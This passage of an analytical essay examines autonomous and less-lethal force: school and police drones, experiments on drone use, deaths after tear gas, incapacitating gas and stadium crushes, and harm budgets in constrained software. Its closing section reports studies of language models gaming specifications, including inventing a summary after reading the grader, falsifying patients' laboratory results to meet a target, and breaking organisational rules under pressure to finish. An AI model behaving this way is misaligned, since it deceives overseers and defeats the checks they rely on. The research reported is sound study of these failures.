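Schools now have similar drones without the Tasers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July 2026 that Mithril Defense, a Texas company that runs the Campus Guardian Angel school service, had agreements to equip at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Deltona High School in Florida, the school with the plan for 39 drones, had installed its system by October. Teachers can raise the alarm, and the company aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds.

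People decide whether to use force with the drones that schools are testing against shooters. Pilots fly the drones from the company's headquarters in Austin, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026), and a company commander decides whether to engage, according to Facilities Dive. The pilots start with a siren and an order to drop the gun and lie down, then use pepper spray, the chief executive said in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). The last step is to ram the attacker. DroneXL (2026) praises the use of human pilots because it keeps a person accountable for each action.

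Ramming may be the most dangerous of these steps. A drone weighing half a kilogram and flying at 60 miles per hour, the top speed in the Inquirer's report, carries about 180 joules, slightly more than the common bean-bag round. The drone's energy would probably spread over a larger area than the round's, but its propellers and hard edges could cut. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones during a real attack, according to Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

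American police fly many more drones, but mainly for surveillance. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had federal waivers that let them automate drones and send them to emergency calls, according to Techdirt's *drone as first responder* coverage. Arming these drones would mostly mean adding a payload. The digital rights group EFF argues that whether police do so depends more on drone companies' ethical commitments than on law. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) warns that legislators have little time left. He followed it in November with *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026).

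### Do people use force more readily when only a machine is at risk?

An autonomous weapon fires only after somebody has decided to deploy it. Lin-Greenberg has tested whether people make that kind of decision more easily when none of their own side can die. His experiments bear on how readily a commander would deploy an autonomous weapon, but they involve remotely piloted aircraft and conflicts between states, so they provide little evidence about what the software does once it is running.

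*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes experiments in which 78 American military officers read that a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the weapons factory. Lin-Greenberg randomly told each officer that the mission would use special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. In every version, the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. A separate experiment asked 1,609 members of the public whether they approved of such a mission, and also varied its chance of success.

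| Force used | Officers who would launch | Public approval, low chance of success | Public approval, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 40% | 77% |

Officers were twice as willing to launch the mission with a drone as with a bomber, and nearly eight times as willing as with ground troops. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between drones and ground troops is too large to be chance. A third of the officers who read about the drone mentioned the low risk to American forces. If a drone and a bomber do the same damage on the ground, twice as many missions would do twice as much damage.

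The results on public opinion are more mixed. In an earlier test, 303 people had to say whether the United States should launch the mission, and the type of force made no measurable difference. In the larger experiment, the type of force did matter, and low risk made force more attractive, but the chance of success mattered more. People preferred ground troops who would probably succeed to a drone that would probably fail.

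Lin-Greenberg also found that using drones can lead people to respond with more restraint. In a wargame, 28 participants with military experience formed seven teams and had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned the aircraft was a drone, and three learned it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three other teams did.

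Seven teams is a small sample, but this pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed-plane group. In the discussions, participants who had lost a drone joked about sending the other country a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 officers, who wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

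This carries over only partly, because the participants were American and mostly military, not the politicians who usually make such decisions, and nobody in a game has to live with the result. Lin-Greenberg showed in another wargame that a rival who expects a mild response may also shoot down more drones. *The Remote Revolution*, his 2026 account of the research, combines the findings and concludes, according to Vercesi (2026), that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

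At the depot, the army that owns the sentry would be the side showing restraint, because soldiers who lose a robot to a stone-thrower have less reason for revenge than soldiers who lose a friend. The people the robot hits may be less restrained. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI had killed their troops by mistake than when a human analyst had made the error. According to MIT Better World, he suggests that they may be angry that the rival let a machine make a life-or-death decision. If people react the same way to a mistaken sponge round, an autonomous sentry could provoke more violence than a soldier who made the same mistake. No experiment seems to have tested this, but it would be similar to the rise in force that Ariel and colleagues blamed on visible Tasers.

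### Judging whether force is needed

Human rights groups object to autonomous force in policing because the law requires a judgement that they think machines cannot make. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases its argument on UN standards for police, which allow force only when it is strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

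A machine could fail the test of necessity by misreading the situation. Software that recognises a weapon in a video may miss a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may also act differently in front of a machine, and it could mistake their fear for aggression. Proportionality requires weighing someone's background, mental state and demands in circumstances that no programmer foresaw. Officers are also supposed to persuade and negotiate before they use force, and Human Rights Watch thought a machine was unlikely to do that as well as a person.

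Protests add further difficulties. A peaceful demonstrator may wear a helmet or gas mask, or carry a mock weapon. Someone who throws a punch may be attacking or defending himself, and violence by a few people does not make the rest of the crowd violent. The sentry in the example looked only for armed people, which is much easier than finding those against whom police may lawfully use force, so its 99 per cent detection rate is generous.

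Some of this depends on predictions about technology, which are less certain than the legal standards. AI systems now hold fluent spoken conversations, so a sentry that talks to people before it fires is easy to imagine, but a frightened or angry person might not listen to it. Human Rights Watch argues that better software would not resolve objections about dignity.

The UN Human Rights Committee says that police must never use fully autonomous systems at an assembly if the systems can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. An autonomous sentry that fires sponge rounds arguably falls outside this ban, although such rounds sometimes kill. The requirements of necessity and proportionality also apply to milder force.

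Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) explicitly covers less-lethal weapons. It argues that a machine following fixed instructions cannot keep reassessing a situation, as officers must, while one that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour becomes unpredictable, so nobody meaningfully controls it. Amnesty also fears an "accountability vacuum", because commanders are responsible for unlawful force they knew or should have known about, but they may not understand what the machine will do.

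The dilemma is real but perhaps less serious than Amnesty suggests. Police officers are unpredictable too, and a machine that adapts only within narrow limits, for instance by choosing when to hold fire, could be safer than one with fixed instructions. Responsibility seems a harder problem. An officer who shocks 100 harmless people will probably be investigated after the first few, but if 100 sentries each shock one harmless person, every case may look like an isolated fault.

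Both organisations want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people. Amnesty notes that such a ban would rule out autonomous weapons in policing altogether, because police use weapons almost entirely against people. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), funded by the Swiss government, is less absolute. It rates a robot green, amber or red on each criterion, and more amber and red ratings call for a stronger justification. But it applies the same extra criteria to every robot built to harm people, lethal or not.

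### A machine that can afford to wait

Defenders of these weapons reply that a machine feels neither fear nor anger. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, told reporters that automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and better aim. Human Rights Watch agrees that a machine would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that it would also lack people's natural inhibition against hurting each other.

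The best version of the reply is Arkin's point that a robot has no life to protect and so can wait. It can let a suspect shoot first, and use the time to watch and call out a warning.

Warning people and waiting before firing could greatly reduce the false alarms. Suppose the sentry warns the 110 people it has flagged and gives them half a minute to stop. If 95 of the 100 harmless people and 2 of the 10 armed people obey, the sentry fires at 8 armed people and 5 harmless ones, instead of all 110. Those five might include people who are deaf, confused or unable to understand the language, so the machine would need some other way to recognise them.

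A robot guarding other people has less time to wait. A school drone cannot wait half a minute while a gunman fires into a classroom, which is why its makers chose a 15-second target. Waiting is most useful when only the machine or a fence is at risk.

The robot's owners also won't necessarily use its ability to wait. To use it, they have to program the delay, accept that some intruders will get further in, and replace the robots that people break. The fear of killing an innocent person gives them a strong reason to do all this when the robot fires rifle bullets. The reason is weaker with sponge rounds, and a designer who thinks the rounds are harmless may decide it is simpler to have the robot fire without waiting.

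## Deaths that follow incapacitation

Researchers who study less-lethal weapons mostly record what the shock, round or gas did to someone's body. The person is then still lying in a road, or running from a trench, and the weapon may have changed his chances of surviving the next few minutes. For each person a weapon affects, the change comes to

**harm that follows = chance that the weapon disables or moves the person × (risk of death or serious injury afterwards − risk if nobody had used the weapon)**

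A gas grenade that only makes a soldier's eyes water can still raise his risk of death. If he has a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next hour in his dugout and a 20 per cent chance in the open, a grenade that drives him out half the time adds 0.5 × 19, or 9.5 percentage points, to his risk. Incapacitation can also lower the risk, as when a soldier who would have died in an assault is incapacitated and taken prisoner instead.

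### Tear gas and open ground in Ukraine

On 20 September 2024, border guards at an observation post near the Ukrainian village of Illinka heard a drone, then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look found a grenade and noticed a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose was blocked for about 20. OPCW (2024), a report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, describes the incident. Two laboratories found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

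Judged by that soldier's symptoms, the grenade worked as a less-lethal weapon should. Three weeks later another grenade fell at the same post, which opposing troops had been shelling since early morning. The guards put on masks, left their dugout by another exit and took an outside passage to a second dugout, where they stayed for the rest of the shift (OPCW, 2025). The gas had made them leave their shelter on a day of heavy shelling.

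Western intelligence services think Russia uses gas grenades in Ukraine to drive soldiers into the open, where they are easier to kill. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that gas has forced many Ukrainian soldiers to break cover, and that conventional weapons then killed them. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Must not become normalized* (2025), drones drop the grenades into dugouts and trenches, which makes the soldiers easy targets for other drones or artillery. The US State Department's *Russia Spreads Disinformation to Cover Up Its Use of Chemical Weapons* (2024) reports that in May 2023 a Russian soldier told the state-controlled Channel 1 that Russian forces used tear gas to "smoke out" Ukrainian troops.

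Ukraine has published running totals of the cases it has recorded.

| Count up to | Recorded cases | Medical care |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | more than 6,900 | more than 2,160 soldiers sought it |
| June 2025 | more than 9,905 | 2,591 soldiers sought it |
| March 2026 | more than 12,500 | no figure |
| November 2026 | about 14,000 | soldiers needed it in about 3,000 cases |

The first two totals, which Ukraine and then Ukraine (2025) gave to the OPCW, start in February 2023. The third, from Ukraine (2026), covers the whole invasion. The last comes from a Ukrainian report of 17 November 2026, summarised in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). If the totals are comparable, reported cases have fallen from about 750 a month in the spring of 2025 to fewer than 200 a month since March 2026. Ukraine has not explained why,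 and soldiers may be reporting fewer of the cases that occur.

By February 2025, Ukraine had attributed three deaths directly to chemicals, or one for every 2,300 cases. All three followed poisoning by a substance it could not identify. Tear gas may not have caused any of them, because Ukraine could not identify most of the munitions, and the Dutch and German intelligence services say Russia also uses chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces.

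Nobody seems to have published a count of soldiers who died after gas drove them into the open. The Dutch ministry says only that far more died this way than from the chemicals. Even if only one case in 100 led to such a death, 14,000 cases would have led to 140, more than 40 times the deaths Ukraine attributes to the chemicals. The true share could be lower, since soldiers with good masks can often stay where they are, or it could be much higher.

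The evidence is strong that somebody used CS, fairly strong that Russia did, and weak on the total. OPCW laboratories confirmed CS in samples from a handful of incidents, and in one of them found traces on the remains of a drone (OPCW, 2025). In those findings, the OPCW did not identify who used the CS. A November 2026 report by Ukraine's investigators concludes that Russian forces dropped the September 2024 grenade from a Mavic 3 drone, relying partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW gave technical help and found that the investigators handled evidence to its standards, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named the commander of a Russian air assault regiment as a suspect, alleging that he had ordered at least seven such attacks.

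On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents "as a method of warfare", which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. They also want the OPCW to use its own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so (Dunya News, 2026, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, carrying a Reuters report). Its envoy to the OPCW says the Ukrainian report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The laboratory results don't depend on that post, because they came from the grenade and the soil. The total of 14,000 is much harder to check, since it comes from one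 of the two armies and covers far more incidents than outside experts could examine.

People piloted these drones and aimed the guns that fired afterwards, so the Ukrainian cases do not show how a machine would choose its targets. But every gas-dropping drone would have complied with a built-in non-lethal-only rule, because none of the drops was meant to kill. An army could make the same drones autonomous and keep the artillery as it is, and neither inspecting the drones' payload nor testing their software would reveal the problem.

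Preventing these deaths would require a rule on what the rest of the army may do to the people the machine drives out. The laws of war protect an enemy who is unconscious or too wounded or sick to defend himself. But a coughing soldier who runs out of a dugout with his rifle can still fight, so he remains a lawful target even though the gas that drove him out was illegal.

### Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam also used a non-lethal weapon to make lethal ones more effective. When reporters revealed in March 1965 that the United States was supplying tear gas there, Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared its use to riot control and said it would spare civilians in places where fighters mixed with them. By February 1966, American helicopters were dropping CS tear gas grenades on an area that B-52s were about to bomb, to drive Viet Cong fighters out of their tunnels and bunkers and into the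 open, where the bombs would be more likely to kill them. The United States went on to use several thousand tonnes of CS in the war.

In less than a year, the use of much the same chemical shifted from sparing civilians to exposing fighters to bombs. A robot's designers may have equally good intentions for its gas, but they will not be there when a commander decides what to fire next.

Tear gas was sometimes used as Rusk described. In September 1965 a Marine battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Leon Utter used it to clear tunnels near Qui Nhon where women and children were sheltering alongside fighters. The marines reported that several hundred people came out without serious injury. Tunnels were usually cleared with explosive grenades or flamethrowers, so the gas almost certainly saved lives. In the formula's terms, the marines waiting at the tunnel mouth made the risk after the gas lower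 than the risk without it, while the bombers made it higher. There is no count of how often each happened, so whether CS saved more people than it helped to kill is unknown.

### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants, some wearing explosive belts, seized a Moscow theatre with 850 to 900 people inside. Early on the third morning, Russian special forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building, then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, roughly one in seven, only a few of them from gunfire.

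Russian officials described the gas as a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. In 2012 scientists at Porton Down, the British military laboratory, reported traces of two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing and in a survivor's urine. Opioids slow breathing as they put people to sleep. An unconscious person on his back can also choke on his tongue or on vomit, which a bystander could prevent by rolling him onto his side.

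It is difficult to put a whole theatre to sleep without killing anyone, because people inhale different amounts and react differently. A simple curve for the share of people whom a drug affects is

**share affected = *d*² / (*d*² + *h*²)**

where *d* is the dose and *h* is the dose that affects half of them. Suppose the dose that kills half the people is 30 times the dose that puts half to sleep. To put 99 per cent to sleep, the attackers need about 10 times the half-sleeping dose, and the curve for deaths then gives 10² / (10² + 30²), or 10 per cent. If they cut the dose until only one person in 1,000 dies, just 47 per cent fall asleep, and anyone still awake may be holding a detonator. The numbers are invented. But a gas that has to work on everyone at once needs an enormous safety margin, and people near the vents will still inhale more than people in the back rows.

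The deaths also depended on the rescue. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had not violated the right to life by deciding to use the gas, since the militants could have blown up the theatre. But it found that the rescue did violate that right, because the evacuation began late, the services involved shared too little information, and there was too little medical treatment and equipment at the scene. Officials had not told doctors what the gas was, although naloxone, a common antidote, can reverse opioid poisoning.

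Most of the victims died before reaching a hospital, and very few of the hundreds who reached one alive died there. This fits the view that faster care would have saved many people, but does not prove it, because those who died in the first minutes may have breathed in the most gas. Russian experts blamed the hostages' exhaustion, dehydration and existing illnesses, much as the manufacturer of Tasers points to drugs and heart disease when people die after being shocked. The court concluded that the gas was nevertheless a main cause.

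None of the militants survived. Soldiers shot many of them as they lay unconscious, and Russian officials justified this by the danger that someone would wake up and set off a bomb. That danger may have been real, but the gas also gave the government a chance to make the arrests that Wood thinks it owes to insurgents it calls criminals. Soldiers arrested nobody inside the theatre. An unconscious person cannot surrender or run away, so his life depends on whoever reaches him first.

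The death rate in Moscow does not carry over to a robot with sponge rounds, because the gas was far more dangerous than anything the depot sentry would carry and officials planned its use over days. But people stunned by the robot would also depend on rescuers, and an army can add sentries without adding medics. If ten sentries stun six people within a few minutes on a fence that one patrol covers, at least one of them will have to wait for help. The wait could kill someone lying face down in a ditch or outside on a freezing night. A sentry could help by calling an ambulance and reporting the exact position and time of the shot, information that Moscow's rescuers badly needed. This would require the sentry's owners to want that function and pay for the ambulance.

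### Crowds that run

On 1 October 2022, fans ran onto the pitch after their team, Arema, lost a football match at the Kanjuruhan stadium in Malang, Indonesia. Police fired tear gas, some of it towards the stands. The crowd rushed for the exits, some of which were shut or only partly open, and 135 people died.

Indonesian police at first denied that the tear gas was responsible, saying the victims had died from a lack of oxygen in the crush. The government's fact-finding team, led by the security minister, Mahfud MD, named the gas as the main cause of the deaths. Doctors who later examined the bodies of two teenage sisters found blunt-force injuries and no trace of gas. These findings are consistent, because tear gas can cause deaths by making people run.

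These deaths happen mostly because CS takes effect much faster than a crowd can leave. A doorway two metres wide lets through two or three people a second when they walk in good order, so 3,000 people need around 20 minutes to leave by it. CS hurts within seconds, so everyone tries to leave at once, and those at the back cannot see that the people at the front have stopped. Once people are packed so tightly that they cannot expand their chests, they suffocate, often while still standing.

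Indonesia's human rights commission counted 45 shots of tear gas that night. There were three deaths for each shot, although the police regarded the gas's direct effects as harmless. About 0.3 per cent of the roughly 42,000 spectators died.

Tear gas has caused fatal crushes. In Lima in 1964, police fired it into the stands after fans protested against a refereeing decision, and 328 people died, by the official count, most of them in stairwells that led down to closed gates. In Accra in 2001, 126 people died in similar circumstances. Haar and colleagues' review of irritants records two deaths, but it leaves out crushes.

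Deaths from falls are easier to trace to the weapon than deaths in a crowd crush. A person who falls when shocked with a Taser does so at once, in front of the officer who fired it, which is probably why falls account for most of the deaths that Axon acknowledged. The people in a stairwell at Kanjuruhan were out of sight of the officers who fired tear gas, and many had done nothing to attract their attention.

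Police officers chose to fire in all three stadiums, so it is unclear from these disasters whether software would have made the same mistake. Software might do better, because it can count the people in a stand and store the width of every gate and which gates are open. A designer could therefore forbid it to fire gas wherever a crowd would take more than a minute or two to leave. But a non-lethal-only constraint would not require this check, since no officer at Kanjuruhan was aiming to kill anyone. A sentry without the check would detect people on a pitch, classify them as intruders and fire.

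Small weapons can also harm several people in a single use. A foam round fired at one man on a crowded staircase may cause everyone around him to fall down the stairs, and it would take a careful investigator to connect a broken hip at the bottom with the shot.

### When incapacitation ends in capture

The largest body of evidence that people survive incapacitation without serious harm comes from ordinary policing. In Bozeman's study, 1,198 of the 1,201 people whom police shocked had mild injuries or none, leaving aside two deaths of uncertain cause. Taser darts fly only a short distance, so an officer was always close enough to handcuff the person, roll him over or call an ambulance. The harm rates for police weapons therefore come from cases in which someone was there to help. Nobody has measured the rates when a machine fires the weapon and the nearest person is ten minutes away, but they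 are very unlikely to be lower.

Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines with no Ukrainian soldier nearby. In May 2023, a Russian soldier trapped in a trench near Bakhmut signaled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines while shells fell around him. Ukraine had already published instructions on how to surrender to a drone. In July 2025, the Third Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and taken prisoners there using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade, the machines first blew up part of the position, and the survivors surrendered when they saw another robot coming.

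There seems to be no public count of how many soldiers have surrendered to machines, or of how many died trying to. Armies have a reason to publicise successful surrenders, which make good videos and may encourage other enemy soldiers to surrender. The few known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often these attempts end in death.

The machines in both cases carried explosives or worked alongside others that did, and the soldiers gave up because they expected to die otherwise. So these captures are weak evidence that soldiers would surrender to a machine that can only stun. A soldier who knows that a robot carries nothing worse than sponge rounds has much less reason to surrender, unless he believes something more dangerous is behind it.

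These cases are better evidence that an army can take prisoners at a distance if it prepares for it. People did the difficult parts. An operator understood a frightened man's gestures and improvised a note, and soldiers at the other end were ready to take him prisoner instead of shooting him. An autonomous drone would need software that recognises surrender, even from someone too badly hurt to raise his arms, and a way to stop every other machine in the area from firing at him. If it managed that, the man would probably be safer than if he had stayed in the trench.

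## When a limit on each action limits the total

Software could forbid a sentry from firing gas into a stadium stand with locked gates, or from shooting a man who has raised his hands. Such checks examine one proposed action at a time. They can make each action safer, but the total harm still depends on how many actions they allow.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a design for an "ethical governor", software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It checks each proposed lethal attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule requires it. Then it searches for a weapon and a firing position that would hit the target without too much damage to the surroundings, accepting more damage for more important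 targets.

The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another test, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

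The software assesses the evidence for each proposed attack separately and keeps no count of earlier ones. It would approve attacks on ten convoys, each beside a taxi, without applying a stricter standard to the last than to the first.

The published governor also tests only lethal responses and treats non-lethal ones as permissible. It requires a positive reason to permit a rifle shot but not a sponge round, so a sentry that carried only sponge rounds under a non-lethal-only rule would never trigger it. Engineers could write constraints for less-lethal force too, but these would still apply to one shot at a time.

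Arkin's group also worked on an "ethical adaptor", which uses a model of moral emotions such as guilt to change a robot's behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. This comes closer to keeping a total of the harm done, but the robot can respond only to harm that it detects or that someone reports.

### Small risks added up

Suppose that each use of a weapon has at most a probability ε of killing someone, whatever happened before, and that each use affects one person. Averages add up, so over *T* uses

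**expected deaths ≤ ε × *T***

This holds even if the uses influence one another. It limits the total only if something limits *T*.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000, which is at the optimistic end of the estimates for Tasers. If an army deploys 1,000 sentries and each uses its weapon ten times a day, they fire 3.65 million times a year. The limit then allows up to 365 expected deaths a year without any sentry breaking it.

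The true number could be lower, because ε is a maximum. To cut the allowance to 10 deaths a year, the army could restrict each sentry to 100 uses a year, or about two a week. Engineers could instead reduce the risk per use to 1 in 365,000, but by the rule of three they would need about 1.1 million uses without a death to show that they had succeeded.

Other automated systems have the same problem. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that allocates capacity on a mobile network. It can take capacity from public-safety services a little at a time, pass every local check, and still miss a required recovery deadline.

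The figure for ε also has to be a maximum. *CASEL* (2026) describes a ledger for AI agents that adds up the estimated harm of each action and blocks any action that would take the sum over a budget. The proof that expected harm stays within the budget works only if no estimate is below the true risk. An estimate that is right on average may still be too low for the people the machine chooses to shoot. If a sentry network has a budget of one death and estimates the risk of death at 1 in 10,000 per shot, the ledger lets it fire 10,000 times. If the true risk is 1 in 500, those shots kill about 20 people.

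### A budget for the whole deployment

Engineers have a standard way to build a limit on the total into the software's objective. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices, in which each choice earns a reward and affects, partly by chance, which situation comes next. A *constrained* Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each step and sets a budget *d* for a whole run. The software then has to find the behaviour that earns the most reward on average, provided that

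**expected total cost over the run ≤ *d***

For the sentries, a run could last a year, with a reward for keeping intruders out and a cost equal to the number of deaths. With a budget of 10 deaths and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per use, the network can fire 100,000 times in the year, so it has to save its shots for the most serious cases. Under a per-action limit, it could fire any number of times as long as each shot met the limit.

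Training often enforces the budget by adjusting a penalty on cost, raising it whenever the average cost is too high. This is the penalty *λ* from the depot sentry's scoring rule, but now the designers choose how many deaths to allow and training finds the penalty, so they no longer have to guess how many points to deduct for a death.

This improves on the governor, but it covers only the harms that designers include in the cost. If the cost counts only deaths, blinding someone adds nothing to it, so a tight budget for deaths could encourage blinding. Suppose the sentry can fire either sponge rounds, which occasionally kill, or a powerful laser that dazzles people and never kills them but sometimes blinds them permanently. The training would favour the laser because it uses none of the budget.

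Later deaths are also easy to miss. A program that recorded only the direct effects of gas would not have counted the deaths of soldiers in Ukraine whom the gas drove into the open. A person whose brain bleeds hours after a fall may die in a hospital with no connection to the sentry's software.

### A budget that holds on average

The budget limits the average cost across runs, so some runs can go far over it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a system that has zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget.

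The same pattern appeared in simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards. The robots were trained with five standard methods and a cost limit of 25 per run, and each trained robot was tested 100 times. On one task, a method called constrained policy optimisation kept the average cost to 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139, and it barely did the task. The methods that did the task well had average costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded the limit even on average.

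*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that, in theory, software that tracks its remaining budget can keep practically every run within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried a version of this, along with three other kinds of stricter constraint. As they tightened the constraints, the robots almost stopped doing the task, yet the worst tenth of runs still had a cost above about 130. Exceeding the budget brought a penalty in training but did not physically stop the robot.

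Several methods did better with simulated running robots that had to obey a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when the robot can reliably be both safe and successful. By analogy, a budget might work well for a sentry that guards an empty fence and can usually turn people back with a loudspeaker, but badly in a dense crowd, where almost any use of force puts bystanders at risk.

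An average also makes one disaster equivalent to many small harms. Suppose each of 135 stadiums has a 1 in 135 chance every season of a crush that kills 135 people, the death toll at Kanjuruhan. Each stadium averages one death a season and so complies with a budget of one death, but a crush of that size happens somewhere in the league about once a season.

### When the world differs from the training

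An autonomous sentry might learn from soldiers pretending to be intruders, then encounter farmers, children and drunk people. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a similar change in simulated diabetes treatment. They trained eight kinds of constrained software to recommend insulin and meals for one simulated patient in each group, then tested them on patients whose bodies responded differently.

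Seven of the eight kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range 83 to 89 per cent of the time, above the 80 per cent target. With new patients, the figure fell to between 74 and 78 per cent, and the software's score for dangerous blood sugar levels moved outside its limit. The eighth did badly with every patient. Training on a single patient is a severe test, so designers with more varied data could expect a smaller drop.

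A filter that predicted the effect of each recommendation and discouraged the risky ones recovered much of the loss, adding as much as 14 percentage points for one group of patients. It did little for software that performed poorly without it. A weapon could have a similar filter, but the diabetes filter adapts to each patient using a stream of glucose readings, while a sentry weapon observes a stranger for a few seconds and usually gets no data on how badly it hurt him.

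### Meeting the rule without serving its purpose

Software maximises the score its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose a sentry earns points for keeping an intruder on the ground until a patrol arrives, and each shock has to stay below a fixed risk. The intruder keeps trying to crawl away, so the sentry shocks him repeatedly for half an hour. Every shock obeys the limit, but the people who wrote the rule did not want this outcome.

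Researchers call this "specification gaming". No public test seems to have looked for it in a weapon, but many recent experiments have looked for it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and office assistants. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some", one model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials. The number of objects it had made no difference, even when it had 10,000. Asked separately, it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. Several other models gave more.

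Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards correct solutions, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit a particular loophole greatly reduced gaming but did not end it.

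Models also break explicit rules to reach a target. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 office tasks with a performance target that was hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one task, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The model rewrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results, claiming to correct data entry errors. Serious violations ranged from none in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent of runs for Grok 4.20. The benchmark compares models under pressure and does not estimate how often they would break rules in ordinary use.

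Where the rule appears also matters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models 97 tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a bill without the required second signature. It put the rule either in the user's request or in one of the organisation's documents. In some runs it also told the model to keep going until the task was done, and sent the model back to work if it stopped.

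| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. In a sample of violations of document rules under pressure, they had written the rule in their own notes 89 per cent of the time. They most often broke rules by using an emergency option when there was no emergency. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent across models.

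A stated penalty may not help. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants, with an environmental regulation that made the lawful suppliers nearly twice as expensive. Some models broke the rule when the penalty was low, as if the savings justified it. The depot sentry is designed to make the same kind of trade-off with its penalty for deaths.

These percentages don't apply to weapons. A sentry's targeting software may work differently from a language model, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to exploit loopholes in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. Newer models are not necessarily safer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on tests generally increased with each release before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, though the rates also depend on how easy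 it is to cheat on each test.

These failures happen because rewarding a system for finishing a job gives it an incentive to get around any rule that blocks it, and an exception meant for emergencies makes that easy. Wood's robot has such an exception, because an overseer can approve lethal force in advance. A payload limit removes that route, since software cannot fire a bullet that nobody has loaded. But it does not stop the sentry from repeatedly shocking the man.

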